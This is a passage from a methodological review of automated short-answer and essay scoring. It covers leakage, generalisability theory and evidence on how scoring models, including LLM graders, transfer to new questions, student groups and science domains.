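When a test holds out a group of students, QWK alone can mislead. In Gayed's data, QWK was 0.531 for essays by German speakers and 0.706 for essays by Turkish speakers, although exact agreement was similar, at 76.5 and 79.8 percent. This was partly because only 15 of the 1,100 German speakers' essays were in the lowest band, and QWK tends to fall when scores are bunched together. But the model's accuracy also differed between groups, which was visible only within individual bands. It correctly placed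 92 percent of Japanese speakers' medium essays but only 64 percent of German speakers', because it tended to score German speakers higher. QWK could mislead in the same way for a grade or school with unusually high or low scores, so results for a new group should include agreement at each score level.

### Counting tasks instead of answers

If a model applies the wrong criteria to a question, it may misscore hundreds of answers for the same reason. Together, those errors are one piece of evidence about how it handles new questions. Testing it on a thousand more answers to the same question would measure that failure more precisely but would not show how well it scores other questions.

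Suppose a researcher tests a model on k new tasks and averages the QWK values. Let σ_T be the standard deviation of the true QWK from task to task, and σ_A the sampling error in one task's QWK, which shrinks as the number of answers grows. The standard error of the average is

SE = √(σ_T²/k + σ_A²/k)

Collecting unlimited answers would remove σ_A's contribution to the standard error, but not σ_T's. If σ_T is 0.15, the standard error can't fall below 0.15/√5 (about 0.067) with five tasks, or 0.15/√22 (about 0.032) with 22 tasks.

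Suppose that 200 answers per task give a σ_A of 0.05. The standard error with five tasks is then 0.071. Scoring ten times as many answers for the same five tasks, 10,000 in all, lowers it only to 0.067, whereas scoring 4,400 answers spread over 22 tasks lowers it to 0.034.

Testing a model on more tasks gives a more precise estimate of how well it transfers. If five tasks average 0.65, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.84, so the model could be of little use on new tasks or better than many task-specific models. With 22 tasks, the interval narrows to about 0.58 to 0.72. Both intervals assume that the tested tasks resemble the ones the model will later score.

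A standard deviation of 0.15 is plausible for short answers. *S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026) cites an experiment by Jiang and Bosch in which GPT-4's QWK ranged from 0.45 to 0.82 across the ASAP questions. Across the eight TOEFL topics, the standard deviation is only about 0.02. All eight ask for an argumentative essay and use one rubric, so they give a fairly precise average. Science tasks vary more, so five ASAP science questions are too few to establish how well a method transfers. Sun and colleagues' German collection has 112 questions, enough to hold out twenty or more.

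Software that computes confidence intervals usually treats every answer as independent, which makes the interval too narrow. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies whether a model's internal states reveal if its answers are correct, avoids this by drawing a random set of questions with replacement, recomputing the result, and repeating this many times to see how much the result varies. Comparisons between two methods use the same draws, so a hard question counts equally against both. Transfer tests could resample scoring tasks in the same way.

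### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during development and makes its results look better than they are. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed research that uses machine learning and found leakage affecting at least 294 studies in 17 fields. They also corrected leakage in studies that predicted civil wars, and the apparent advantage of complex models over older statistical methods disappeared.

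In scoring, leakage between training and test data probably happens most often because the same students appear in both. Suppose 500 students answer 20 science questions each, and a researcher holds out five questions but keeps all the students. The model then trains on 15 answers from every student it is tested on. It may learn to associate a spelling habit or turn of phrase with a student who usually scores well, which would help it predict scores on the held-out questions even if it had learned nothing about those questions.

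*A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) shows how much this kind of overlap can matter in medical imaging. It compared two ways of splitting a set of images for detecting leukaemia. When images of the same patient could fall on both sides of the split, one model scored 0.920 on a measure of how well it separated sick from healthy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When each patient's images stayed on one side, it scored 0.880. A second model's score fell by almost the same amount. The effect may differ in size for student writing, but the same remedy applies, and *Does Continued Pretraining on a Learner Corpus Improve Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) uses it by keeping all essays by one learner on the same side of the split.

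Splitting both students and tasks seems to waste data, but every part of the grid has a use. With 400 training students and 100 new ones, the 10,000 answers divide as follows:

| | 400 training students | 100 new students |
|---|---|---|
| **15 training tasks** | 6,000 answers to train the generic model | 1,500 answers to test it on familiar tasks |
| **5 new tasks** | 2,000 answers to train the task-specific models | 500 answers to test transfer |

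The 500 answers in the last cell can test both the generic model and the task-specific models that set its ceilings, so both are compared on the same students and tasks. The researcher can also run the generic model on the 2,000 answers beside them. If it agrees better with human scores on those than on the 500, a likely cause is that its training data included other answers from the same students.

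Near-duplicate tasks are harder to spot. The Israeli project's questions about smoking and anaemia had different wording but the same rubric, so training on one and testing on the other would be an easy test of transfer. Even exact copies can go unnoticed. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), which is about translating problems into formal logic, used separate identifiers for its training and test problems, but a check of the text showed that 31.4 percent of the test rows repeated a training problem word for word. The paper reports its detection score both with the repeated problems (0.961) and without them (0.955), so readers can see that the effect was small.

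With large language models, test answers can leak into training in a way that no data split can prevent. The ASAP answers have been public since 2012, and a model's developers may have included them, with their scores, in its training text. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* used SciEntsBank, which is also public, so its three commercial models may have been trained on some of the answers. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of AI tests, recommends treating results on public test sets as upper bounds unless there is evidence that the test data did not leak into training. Seuti and Ray Choudhury keep the human scores for the test sets of 14 grading datasets on a private server, where researchers submit predictions and receive only the results. This helps against future leakage, but most of the 14 datasets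 were already public, so new questions with newly written answers are safer.

Scored examples in a prompt can leak into the test set too. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, the test group of 570 students included five whose work served as examples, so the model graded each of them with that student's own graded answer in the prompt. Five students can't change the average much in a group that size, but the same mistake in a class of 30 could.

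### Splitting the variance among students, tasks and scorers

Generalisability theory is a statistical method for finding out where differences between scores come from. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) contrasts it with classical test theory, which lumps all measurement error into one term. If every student answers every task and every scorer scores every answer, the variance of the scores divides into seven parts:

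| Source of variance | What a large value means |
|---|---|
| Student | Students differ in overall ability, which the test is meant to measure |
| Task | Some tasks are harder than others |
| Scorer | Some scorers are more generous than others |
| Student × task | Students do well on different tasks |
| Student × scorer | A scorer favours certain students' writing on every task |
| Task × scorer | A scorer is generous on some tasks and strict on others |
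| Everything else | Scorers misjudge particular answers, plus random error |

A scoring model that transfers badly adds to the last two rows. It may score answers too low on one task and too high on another, or rank the answers to a new task incorrectly.

The method also predicts how reliable a longer test would be. Write σ² for each variance, with p for students, t for tasks and s for scorers. For ranking students by their average over n_t tasks and n_s scorers, the error variance is

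σ²(δ) = σ²_pt/n_t + σ²_ps/n_s + σ²_pts,e/(n_t n_s)

and the generalisability coefficient is σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²(δ)), which is 1 when there is no error. More scorers can't reduce the first term, because only more tasks will do that. Where the actual score matters, as with a pass mark, the error also includes the task, scorer and task × scorer variances.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, does a similar calculation with simulated scores. Three language models score 120 written requests, with four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. Repeated runs of one combination agree at 0.91 to 0.94, but the coefficient for a single score is only 0.74 when other models and wordings count as equally acceptable. Five runs raise it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88. Extra runs of the same combination add little,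 just like extra answers to the same five tasks.

*Validation of automated scoring for learning progression-aligned Next Generation Science Standards*, published in *Frontiers in Education* in 2022, applied generalisability theory to answers from 932 students, mostly in grades 6 to 8. The 19 questions tested scientific argument about dissolving sugar, growing bacteria and the behaviour of gases. The researchers compared three ways of scoring. Human coders marked whether each part of an argument was present and combined the marks into one score. One set of models predicted the separate marks, which the researchers combined in the same way, and another set predicted the overall score directly. Each question had its own models, tested by cross-validation.

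The researchers treated the three ways of scoring and the 19 questions as samples from larger sets, and tested whether scores varied across either. Both effects were statistically significant, so they concluded that they could not generalise over scoring methods or questions. The question effect alone proves little, because it would appear even with perfect scoring if some questions were harder than others. A more informative result is that the scoring methods clearly disagreed on only four questions. On three about gases, the models that predicted the overall score directly gave lower scores than the human coders. On one about sugar, both kinds of model gave lower average scores than the humans.

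The sugar question asked students to compare two classmates' arguments about why sugar seems to vanish in water, and to explain why one was stronger. Its rubric had a separate category for vague claims. The models that scored each part of an answer separately sometimes classified a vague claim as definite, which raised the answer's score from 1 to 2. The study concludes that the greatest risks come from rubrics that need interpretation and from questions about more advanced argument. Each model had trained on the question it scored, so these problems arose even without transfer, and the study can't show how large the differences would be after it.

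*Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) gives a clearer example of a task × scorer effect. It compared human scorers, a trained model and a large language model on two tasks for teachers. The large language model was the most lenient scorer on both, but its leniency was 0.93 logits on one task and 5.19 logits on the other. A correction estimated from the first task would have been far too small for the second.

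A model's scores also depend on choices made while building it. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) notes that two scoring systems built by the same procedure can score the same answer differently, and proposes treating them like two human raters. For a transfer test, this means training the model several times and checking whether it fails on the same tasks each time. The number of tasks needed may also depend on the students. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* describes studies of PEG, an essay-scoring program, in elementary schools. PEG was about as reliable as human raters for most children, but reliable scores for struggling writers required more tasks or more ratings.

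### Generalisation and extrapolation in a validity argument

A teacher who reads a score of 2 on the solar-cell task usually wants to know whether the student can reason about energy. The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed setting out the steps from the student's answer to such a conclusion as an argument, so that researchers can test each one. Scoring goes from the answer to the score, and depends on applying the rubric correctly. Generalisation goes from the score to the average the student would get over many comparable tasks and scorers. Extrapolation goes from that average to what the student can do outside the test, such as explaining an unfamiliar device in the laboratory.

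A machine-learned scoring model can weaken any of these steps. Cross-validation on one task tests only the scoring step. Tests on unseen questions and new groups of students provide evidence about generalisation, because they show whether the model's scores mean the same thing on other tasks and for other students. None of the designs in the ladder tests extrapolation, which requires a separate measure of the same skill, such as an interview in which the student explains the phenomenon aloud.

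Kishore's simulation shows how a model can do well on generalisation and still measure partly the wrong thing. The simulated language models are deliberately set to reward longer answers more than the human raters do. Their combined scores still meet the usual standards, with a correlation of 0.88 with the average human score, a QWK of 0.72 and almost no difference in the mean. The bias also inflates the generalisability coefficient, because all three models share it and the calculation counts it as a real difference between answers. Kishore detects the bias only by checking whether the gap between model and human scores grows with answer length. The gap grows by 0.23 points on a scale of 0 to 5 for each standard deviation in length.

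## Transfer to new tasks in the same subject

Models score some science tasks much better than others, even when a separate model is trained on answers to each task. Part of any drop in agreement on a new task may therefore occur because that task is harder to score.

### How much tasks differ before any transfer

In *Examining the Effect of Assessment Construct Characteristics on Machine Learning Scoring*, Haudek and Zhai (2024) compared 17 tasks in which middle-school students had to construct or critique scientific arguments. They trained a separate model for each task, using the same number of human-scored answers (361) each time. Cohen's kappa with the human scores averaged 0.60 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.89. Haudek and Zhai describe these values as "good to almost perfect", which is generous at the lower end, since "moderate" agreement starts at 0.41 on the widely used Landis and Koch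 scale. Because models trained on the tasks themselves differed this much, a generic model's reaching 0.89 on one of these tasks and 0.38 on another wouldn't be evidence of poor transfer.

Experts also rated the complexity, diversity and structure of what each task was meant to assess. Agreement was lower on tasks with higher complexity and diversity, and showed a weaker downward trend for structure. Seventeen tasks is a small number for separating the effects of three features, especially if complex tasks also tend to be diverse.

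In *Using automated analysis to assess middle school students' competence with scientific argumentation*, Wilson, Haudek and colleagues suggest why harder tasks are more difficult to score automatically. They used 933 students' answers to argumentation tasks in three science contexts, and agreement was slightly lower on the tasks that called for more advanced arguments. Answers to those tasks used more complex language, and few reached the higher levels, so the models had few examples of those levels to learn from. More data could provide more high-level answers but wouldn't make the language simpler. Wilson and colleagues got better agreement by training a model for each component of an argument, such as an accurate claim or sufficient evidence, and then combining the results. On some tasks, however, this approach showed bias in scoring English learners compared with other students.

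The topic may also matter. *Exploring Key Features for Effective Machine Learning Scoring of Science Constructed Responses*, presented in April 2026 at the annual meeting of the American Educational Research Association, reports on 168 models for nine questions about food, energy and water systems. The researchers examined five features of the questions and found that two of them, a focus on water and the question's structure, significantly affected kappa. But the models covered only nine questions, so the apparent effect of water could come from something else about the few questions that focused on it.

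Large language models that score from a prompt need no scored answers for training, but they also do much better on some kinds of task than on others. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared structured physics questions, essays and scientific plots. On the structured questions, the models ranked answers much as human markers did, even without a solution to consult. Their marking improved when they were given a correct solution and worsened when they were given a false one. On essays, the correlation between the models' ranking and the human one was only about 0.1, and about zero when the models had a marking scheme. On plots, agreement was strong without any reference material. The researchers attribute this to models doing best when the work has visible features that lead people and models to the same stable judgement. Essay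 markers have to weigh content, argument, style and coherence against each other, which is harder to do consistently.

### Questions that differ only in species and trait

Swapping the example is one of the smallest changes a test developer can make to a task. A family of US evolution questions does this with a template that asks how biologists would explain that a living species with some trait evolved from an ancestor without it, or the reverse. *Applying Computerized-Scoring Models of Written Biological Explanations across Courses and Colleges* (2011) used four versions, about shrews' incisors, snails' feet, fishes' fins and flies' wings. Human scorers marked which of five key ideas each answer contained: variation, heredity, competition, limited resources and differential survival. One student explained that a mutation gave a snail a large foot, that this snail produced more offspring,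 and that it passed the trait on. The answer earned credit for three ideas, and it would earn the same credit on the fish question if "fin" replaced "foot".

Swapping the example therefore causes little concept shift, but it can still change what students write. Earlier research had shown that the organism and trait affect how students reason about evolution, so the 2011 team used only animals with familiar, functional traits.

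In 2012 the same research group tested how much such differences affect a scoring model. They used 2,260 explanations by 565 undergraduates to train and test SIDE, a program that relies only on the words in an answer. The explanations responded to two sets of prompts that differed in features such as species and trait. SIDE agreed best with the human scorers when each model learned from and scored answers to a single prompt. Agreement declined when the researchers built and tested models on groups of prompts or on a whole set, even though the prompts were closely related and pooling gives a model more answers to learn from.

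*EvoGrader* (2014) describes the group's next system, a free web tool trained on far more data. It has nine word-feature classifiers, six for scientific ideas and three for naive ones, such as the belief that species acquire traits because they need them. The developers trained it on 10,270 explanations, which two raters had spent about 685 hours scoring. The 2,978 people who wrote the explanations ranged from students who weren't majoring in biology to professors of evolutionary science. The developers then tested the tool on 1,100 new answers to its own family of 86 questions and 1,100 answers to another researcher's question about the evolution of orchid leaves.

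*EvoGrader* reports the results below for each idea. The "found" columns give recall, the share of answers containing an idea in which the tool detected it.

| Idea | Orchid answers containing it | Kappa, own questions | Kappa, orchid question | Found, own questions | Found, orchid question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | 21.5% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 90.5% | 78.8% |
| Heredity | 22.3% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 84.6% | 80.4% |
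| Competition | 2.2% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 94.4% | 87.5% |
| Limited resources | 22.4% | 0.94 | 0.81 | 94.7% | 73.2% |
| Differential survival | 55.8% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| Non-adaptive change | 0.1% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Naive: need or goal | 29.0% | 0.85 | 0.87 | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| Naive: use and disuse | 4.3% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 84.4% | 61.7% |
| Naive: individuals adapt | 9.7% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 73.5% | 52.3% |

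The average kappa fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, but kappa for limited resources fell by 0.14. Kappa for differential survival barely changed, and kappa for needs and goals rose slightly. The perfect result for non-adaptive change means little, because only about one in 1,100 orchid answers contained the idea.

Most of the new errors were omissions. About 246 orchid answers mentioned limited resources, and the tool missed about 66 of them while wrongly crediting only about one answer that didn't. Recall fell for seven of the nine ideas, whereas precision, the share of the tool's detections that were correct, fell for only two. This is the pattern one would expect if the tool had learned to look for particular words. Students can describe a shortage of resources in many ways, and those who write about a plant may name light or water where others name food. Expressions of need vary less, since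 the word pairs the developers found crucial for detecting them, "had to" and "so that", can be used about any organism. On a new question, a tool like this will probably give students too little credit for the scientific ideas they express and overlook some misconceptions.

The comparison has a serious confound. The answers to the tool's own questions all came from one Midwestern university, while the orchid answers came from 59 institutions, so differences between the students may explain some of the loss. The test also included only one new question. It did not include a model trained on orchid answers, which would have indicated how well that question could be scored.

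### One question in two units

Bradford, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Building Robust Content Scoring Models for Student Explanations*, came closer to isolating what changes between tasks. They used the same question in two environmental science units, asking whether an environmental hazard affects everyone in the same way, and gave each answer three separate scores. The hazard is particulate pollution from incomplete combustion in a seventh-grade unit on chemical reactions and asthma, and extreme heat in urban heat islands, the parts of a city that heat up most, in a ninth-grade unit on climate change. Both units cover redlining, the past US practice of denying loans in certain neighbourhoods, largely because of their residents' race.

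The scores differ in how much of their content the two units share:

| Score | Scale | What earns credit | Across the two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary | 0–2 | Science ideas, and links between them | Different ideas: combustion products and asthma in one, sunlight, surfaces and greenery in the other |
| Justice | 0–2 | Ideas about past policies and social injustice, and links between them | The same ideas |
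| Knowledge integration | 1–5 | The number of target ideas, of either kind, that the student links | The same rule, applied to partly different ideas |

The training data were 1,690 answers from the asthma unit and 548 from the heat unit. Two raters scored them after reaching a kappa above 0.85 on all three scores in a double-scored sample. For each score, the team fine-tuned one model on the asthma answers, one on the heat answers and one on both sets together. The models were versions of BERT, and they received only the student's answer. The team then tested all nine models on 100 newly collected answers from each unit. The QWK values were:

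| Trained on | Tested on | Knowledge integration | Disciplinary | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Asthma | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Heat | Asthma | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Both | Asthma | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Heat | Heat | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Asthma | Heat | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Both | Heat | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

On asthma answers, the heat-trained Disciplinary model reached 0.55, compared with 0.93 for the asthma-trained one. The gap was much smaller for the Justice score, where the heat-trained model reached 0.82 and the asthma-trained one 0.93. A model trained to credit trees and hot surfaces has not learned to credit soot and carbon monoxide, but it can recognise redlining in either unit.

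In the other direction, the asthma-trained models matched the heat-trained ones on heat answers for two of the scores and beat them on Justice. But the heat-trained models are a low standard for judging transfer, because they had only a third as much training data. The Disciplinary model trained on both units reached 0.83 on heat answers, so the asthma-trained model fell at least 0.08 short of what was achievable, with 0.75.

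Some simple arithmetic removes much of the distortion from unequal training sets. Write Q(A,H) for the QWK of the asthma-trained model on heat answers, and so on. The average loss from switching units is

loss = ½ [Q(A,A) − Q(A,H) + Q(H,H) − Q(H,A)]

If a larger training set raises a model's QWK by the same amount on both tests, that advantage cancels out, as does any difference in how hard the two test sets are. The cancellation is only approximate, since extra data may not help equally on both tests. The loss is 0.19 for the Disciplinary score, whose content differs most between the units, 0.08 for knowledge integration, and −0.01 for Justice, whose content is the same in both units.

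Bradford and colleagues had expected their models to transfer fairly well, although they knew that models of this type often don't. They reasoned that ideas specific to one unit would rarely come up in the other, so a phrase that earned a high score in one was unlikely to earn a low score in the other. If so, the heat-trained Disciplinary model mainly lacked vocabulary, and training on answers from both units should help without creating conflicts. Consistent with this, the combined model had the highest QWK on both units for the Disciplinary score. That result doesn't measure transfer to a new task, though, because the combined model's training data included answers from both units.

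The Justice score was an exception, since the asthma-trained model did better than the combined model on both units. On heat answers, the difference came largely from six responses that the asthma-trained model scored correctly and the combined model scored too low. In one of them, a student wrote that people of colour are more likely to be affected because of redlining and housing zoning. The human score was 2, and the combined model gave it a 1. Bradford and colleagues suggest that the asthma answers expressed the justice ideas more consistently, so adding the heat answers may have made the pattern less clear.

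High Justice scores were rare in training. The means and standard deviations that Bradford and colleagues report imply about 8 full scores among the 548 heat answers and about 16 among the 1,690 asthma answers. The average Justice score was 0.21 in the heat training data but 0.66 in the heat test set, for which the team had chosen a balanced sample of answers. The heat-trained model's predictions on that test set averaged 0.45. Its QWK of 0.70 on its own unit may therefore reflect too few high-scoring examples in training, and comparing it with the asthma-trained model's 0.83 overstates the success of transfer.

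Other features of the design also limit the conclusions. The first author scored all the test answers alone, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed on them. If QWK varies from sample to sample roughly as a correlation does, a value of 0.55 from 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.07. The Disciplinary gap of 0.38 is far too large to be chance, but the difference of 0.04 between the two Justice models on heat answers could easily be. The 100 asthma answers came from just 56 students, who answered the question up to three times, so they carry less information than answers from 100 different people. The two units also had different students, because one teacher taught asthma to seventh graders and two taught heat to ninth graders. The Justice scores and the others aren't fully comparable either, because the Justice models started from SciBERT, a version of BERT trained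 on scientific papers, and the others from ordinary BERT.

Bradford and colleagues conclude that models developed in one unit "generate educationally useful scores in the other". That is fair for five of the six transfers, but the sixth, at 0.55, is well below their own threshold of 0.70.

### Which parts of a score carry over

In both the evolution and the environmental science experiments, components of the score transferred well when students expressed them in similar words across examples, as they did with ideas about need, survival or redlining. Components whose vocabulary depended on the example, such as limited resources or the products of combustion, transferred worst.

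Overall scores combine both kinds of component, so their losses were moderate. When the evolution tool sorted whole answers into scientific, mixed, naive or no reasoning, its kappa was 0.82 on its own questions and 0.77 on the orchid question. Acceptable agreement on the overall score can hide poor agreement on a component. When two models trained on heat answers were tested on asthma answers, the knowledge integration model reached 0.79, which would pass the usual threshold, but the Disciplinary model reached only 0.55. A teacher who used the overall score to decide whether to reteach combustion could be misled, so a transfer test should report agreement for each component.

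These experiments also used rubrics that favour transfer. Bradford and colleagues' rubrics give credit for ideas and the links between them, and don't penalise incorrect ideas. In the evolution project, only accurate statements counted, but scoring depended mostly on recognising key terms and short phrases. The same phrase can be right for one of the two questions about melting ice and wrong for the other, but this rarely happened between tasks in either project. On questions like the melting-ice pair, a model that receives only the student's answer will probably lose much more accuracy. Newer models trained on many tasks also receive the rubric, and researchers tested several of them on unseen questions in 2026.

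Written scoring instructions show a similar split between general and task-specific content. *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (2026) automatically improved the instructions a language model used to score one question, then tested them on other questions. In 62 to 76 percent of these transfers, agreement on the new question was higher than with the unimproved instructions, with a median relative gain of 11 to 18 percent. The researchers attribute the gains to general rules, such as how to treat vague phrasing and when to count overlapping points as one.

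The transferred instructions rarely did as well as instructions improved on the new question itself. Only 3 percent of transfers matched or beat the latter when the procedure started from loosely structured instructions, compared with 27 percent when it started from highly structured ones. The loose start let the procedure write rules that fitted one question closely. It produced the best or second-best agreement of all the methods compared on seven of the ten questions, but its rules were the least useful on other questions.

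## Transfer to other subjects

The effect of changing subject is the agreement a scoring model loses beyond what it loses on new questions in familiar subjects. The clearest evidence comes from a 2013 competition that measured the two losses separately. The best score fell by 0.13 on new questions and by only another 0.02 when the questions came from new areas of science.

### The SemEval-2013 competition

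In *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013), nine teams entered programs for labelling short science answers. Each program received a question, a reference answer and a student's answer of one or two sentences. One question asked how students had separated salt from water. The reference answer was that the water was evaporated, leaving the salt, and one student wrote that it "dried up and left the salt".

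The programs chose among five labels, intended to help tutoring software give feedback:

- **Correct:** a complete paraphrase of the reference answer
- **Partially correct but incomplete:** some of the required information
- **Contradictory:** a statement that conflicts with the reference answer
- **Irrelevant:** about the subject, but without the required information
- **Non-domain:** no subject content, such as "I don't know"

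A three-way version of the competition kept the labels "correct" and "contradictory" and merged the rest into "incorrect". A two-way version separated correct answers from all others.

The answers came from two collections, Beetle and SciEntsBank. Beetle contains students' replies to 56 questions from a tutoring program about basic electricity and electronics. SciEntsBank contains answers to 197 assessment questions from 15 science modules. The organisers treated each module as a separate domain and held out all the questions from three modules as the unseen-domain test. Beetle covers a single subject, so it has no such test.

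| Number of answers | Beetle | SciEntsBank |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,941 | 4,969 |
| Unseen answers | 439 | 540 |
| Unseen questions | 819 | 733 |
| Unseen domains | – | 4,562 |

The organisers removed some questions that depended on charts, as well as questions with several unrelated correct answers. This probably made transfer easier, because a program could compare each answer with one reference answer.

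### How much the new domains cost

The table shows weighted F1 scores for the five-way version on SciEntsBank. Weighted F1 averages the F1 for each label in proportion to how common the label is. ETS entered two quite different systems.

| System | Unseen answers | Unseen questions | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS, run 2 | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.434 |
| CoMeT | 0.598 | 0.299 | 0.252 |
| SoftCardinality | 0.537 | 0.492 | 0.471 |
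| ETS, run 1 | 0.535 | 0.487 | 0.447 |
| Average of all nine entries | 0.496 | 0.402 | 0.392 |
| Word-overlap baseline | 0.435 | 0.402 | 0.396 |

The drops of 0.13 and 0.02 compare the best score on each test, but those scores came from two different systems. ETS's run 2 scored highest on unseen answers and SoftCardinality on the other two tests. Averaging all nine entries compares the same systems on every test, and the pattern is similar, with a drop of 0.09 on new questions and another 0.01 on new domains.

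Individual systems differed widely in how well they transferred. ETS's run 2 scored 0.08 higher on new domains than on new questions in familiar domains, while CoMeT scored 0.05 lower. Both were among the best on new answers to familiar questions, but on new questions they did worse than a baseline that mainly counted words shared with the reference answer. SoftCardinality, which also relied on text overlap, was less accurate on familiar questions, but its accuracy dropped little on new ones.

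The pattern also depends on how many labels the task uses. In the three-way version, the best weighted F1 fell by 0.08 on new questions and by another 0.01 on new domains. In the two-way version, where programs only had to tell correct answers from the rest, the best macro-F1 fell from 0.768 to 0.737 on new questions and to 0.705 on new domains. Here, changing the domain lowered the score about as much as changing the question, though both drops were small.

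Even within Beetle's one narrow subject, the best five-way score fell from 0.705 on unseen answers to 0.614 on unseen questions.

### Later results on the same tests

Language models have since greatly reduced the loss on new questions. Wang and Ormerod (2024), in *Generative Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation for Automated Short Answer Scoring*, tested Anthropic's Claude models of that time. Their system stored the scored training answers, found those most similar to each new answer, and put them in the prompt with the question and reference answer. They compared it with earlier systems, including a fine-tuned transformer that Sung, Dhamecha and Mukhi reported in 2019. These are macro-F1 values for the three-way version of SciEntsBank:

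| System | Year | Unseen answers | Unseen questions | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMeT | 2013 | 0.640 | 0.380 | 0.404 |
| SoftCardinality | 2013 | 0.555 | 0.469 | 0.486 |
| Fine-tuned transformer | 2019 | 0.720 | 0.575 | 0.579 |
| Claude 3 Haiku with retrieval | 2024 | 0.749 | 0.663 | 0.656 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with retrieval | 2024 | 0.785 | 0.744 | 0.733 |

CoMeT's score fell by 0.26 on new questions, the 2019 model's by 0.15 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by only 0.04. On new domains, the scores changed by at most a further 0.03 in either direction. The test set is public, so it may have leaked into Claude's training data and raised its results.

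Adding scored answers from the new domains to the store of examples removed the loss. Without retrieved examples, Claude 3 Haiku reached 0.659 on unseen domains. When Wang and Ormerod moved a fifth of that test set, about 910 scored answers, into the store, the result rose to 0.773. That is slightly higher than Haiku's result on unseen answers, but the questions were no longer new to the system.

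Wang and Ormerod's results on Beetle are much harder to believe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled 74 percent of unseen answers correctly but only 22 percent of answers to unseen questions, where labelling every answer "correct" would have achieved 42 percent. Sonnet's macro-F1 was 0.145, far below the 0.552 that ETS's run 2 reached in 2013. A fault in the experiment seems more likely than a real failure to transfer, especially as all three Claude models did about equally badly.

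The newest results also show little difference in performance between new questions and new domains. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open language models with one to eight billion parameters. Each model received the question, a sample solution, the student's answer and a description of every score level. The largest model reached a macro-F1 of 0.747 on SciEntsBank's unseen questions and 0.741 on its unseen domains, using the version of the method they also used in their transfer experiments. Results for the other three models ranged from 0.045 higher on new questions to 0.038 higher on new domains. These values aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the researchers regrouped the labels as correct, partially correct and incorrect.

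### Why a new domain adds so little

A model has no scored answers to a new question, even if it has trained on other questions from the same domain. It has to rely largely on the more general skill of comparing the student's answer with the reference answer, which is much the same for a question about minerals as for one about fruit.

An experiment by Wang and Ormerod supports this explanation. They varied what Claude 3 Haiku received and measured macro-F1 on the three-way version of SciEntsBank:

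| Input | Unseen answers | Unseen questions | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.695 | 0.243 | 0.317 |
| Answer and question | 0.727 | 0.411 | 0.423 |
| Answer and reference answer | 0.728 | 0.473 | 0.526 |
| All three | 0.749 | 0.663 | 0.656 |

The retrieved examples largely made up for the missing question and reference answer on familiar questions, but not on new ones. There, macro-F1 fell by more than half when the model was given only the student's answer. A new domain made much less difference than whether the model had information about the expected answer.

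This evidence covers a narrow range of subjects. All 15 domains are science modules with short answers and the same labels, so an "unseen domain" is closer to a new unit in a science course than to a different subject such as history. The test includes only three new domains, and another three might have produced a larger drop in performance or none. The results suggest that when a model already has no examples from the question it is scoring, a new science topic reduces its performance only slightly more, but they don't show how much performance would drop in another school subject.

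### What changes between subjects

Subjects differ in what a scorer has to recognise. Correct answers to some questions almost have to contain certain terms, such as "evaporation" for separating salt from water, and a model can often score them from vocabulary alone. When a question asks students to argue for a position, two good answers may share hardly any words, and the scorer has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

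To score answers that contain units, a model has to treat "0.5 kg" and "500 g" as the same mass, and "12 N" and "12 J" as a force and an amount of energy, even though they differ by only one letter. In a calculation, a student may make an early mistake but use the right method afterwards. Some rubrics give credit for those later steps, so the model has to assess the student's working as well as the result.

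An explanation of causes must show which event caused which. Suppose a student has to explain why a drought reduces the number of foxes. Less rain means fewer plants, so there are fewer rabbits and less food for foxes. An answer that says the rabbits declined because there were fewer foxes reverses one of these links. But a history answer that lists three separate reasons can often give them in any order without losing credit.

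A model trained in one subject may learn scoring rules that don't suit another. If it learned to give credit for required terms in biology, it might give a low score to a good ethics argument that uses none of them. This is a form of concept shift, in which both the ideas that earn credit and the way credit is awarded can change between subjects.

### Where separately trained models agree best

Research on automated scoring often reports results by subject, but most such results don't measure transfer. Zhai, Shi and Nehm (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Science Assessments*, analysed 110 figures for agreement between human and machine scores. The mean kappa was 0.64, and the values ranged from 0.09 to 0.97. They examined how strongly six factors were associated with this variation, using the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation that lies between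 categories of a factor:

| Factor | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | 0.45 |
| Subject | 0.42 |
| Assessment format | 0.28 |
| Construct (the knowledge or skill assessed) | 0.21 |
| Type of machine supervision | 0.17 |
| School level | 0.15 |

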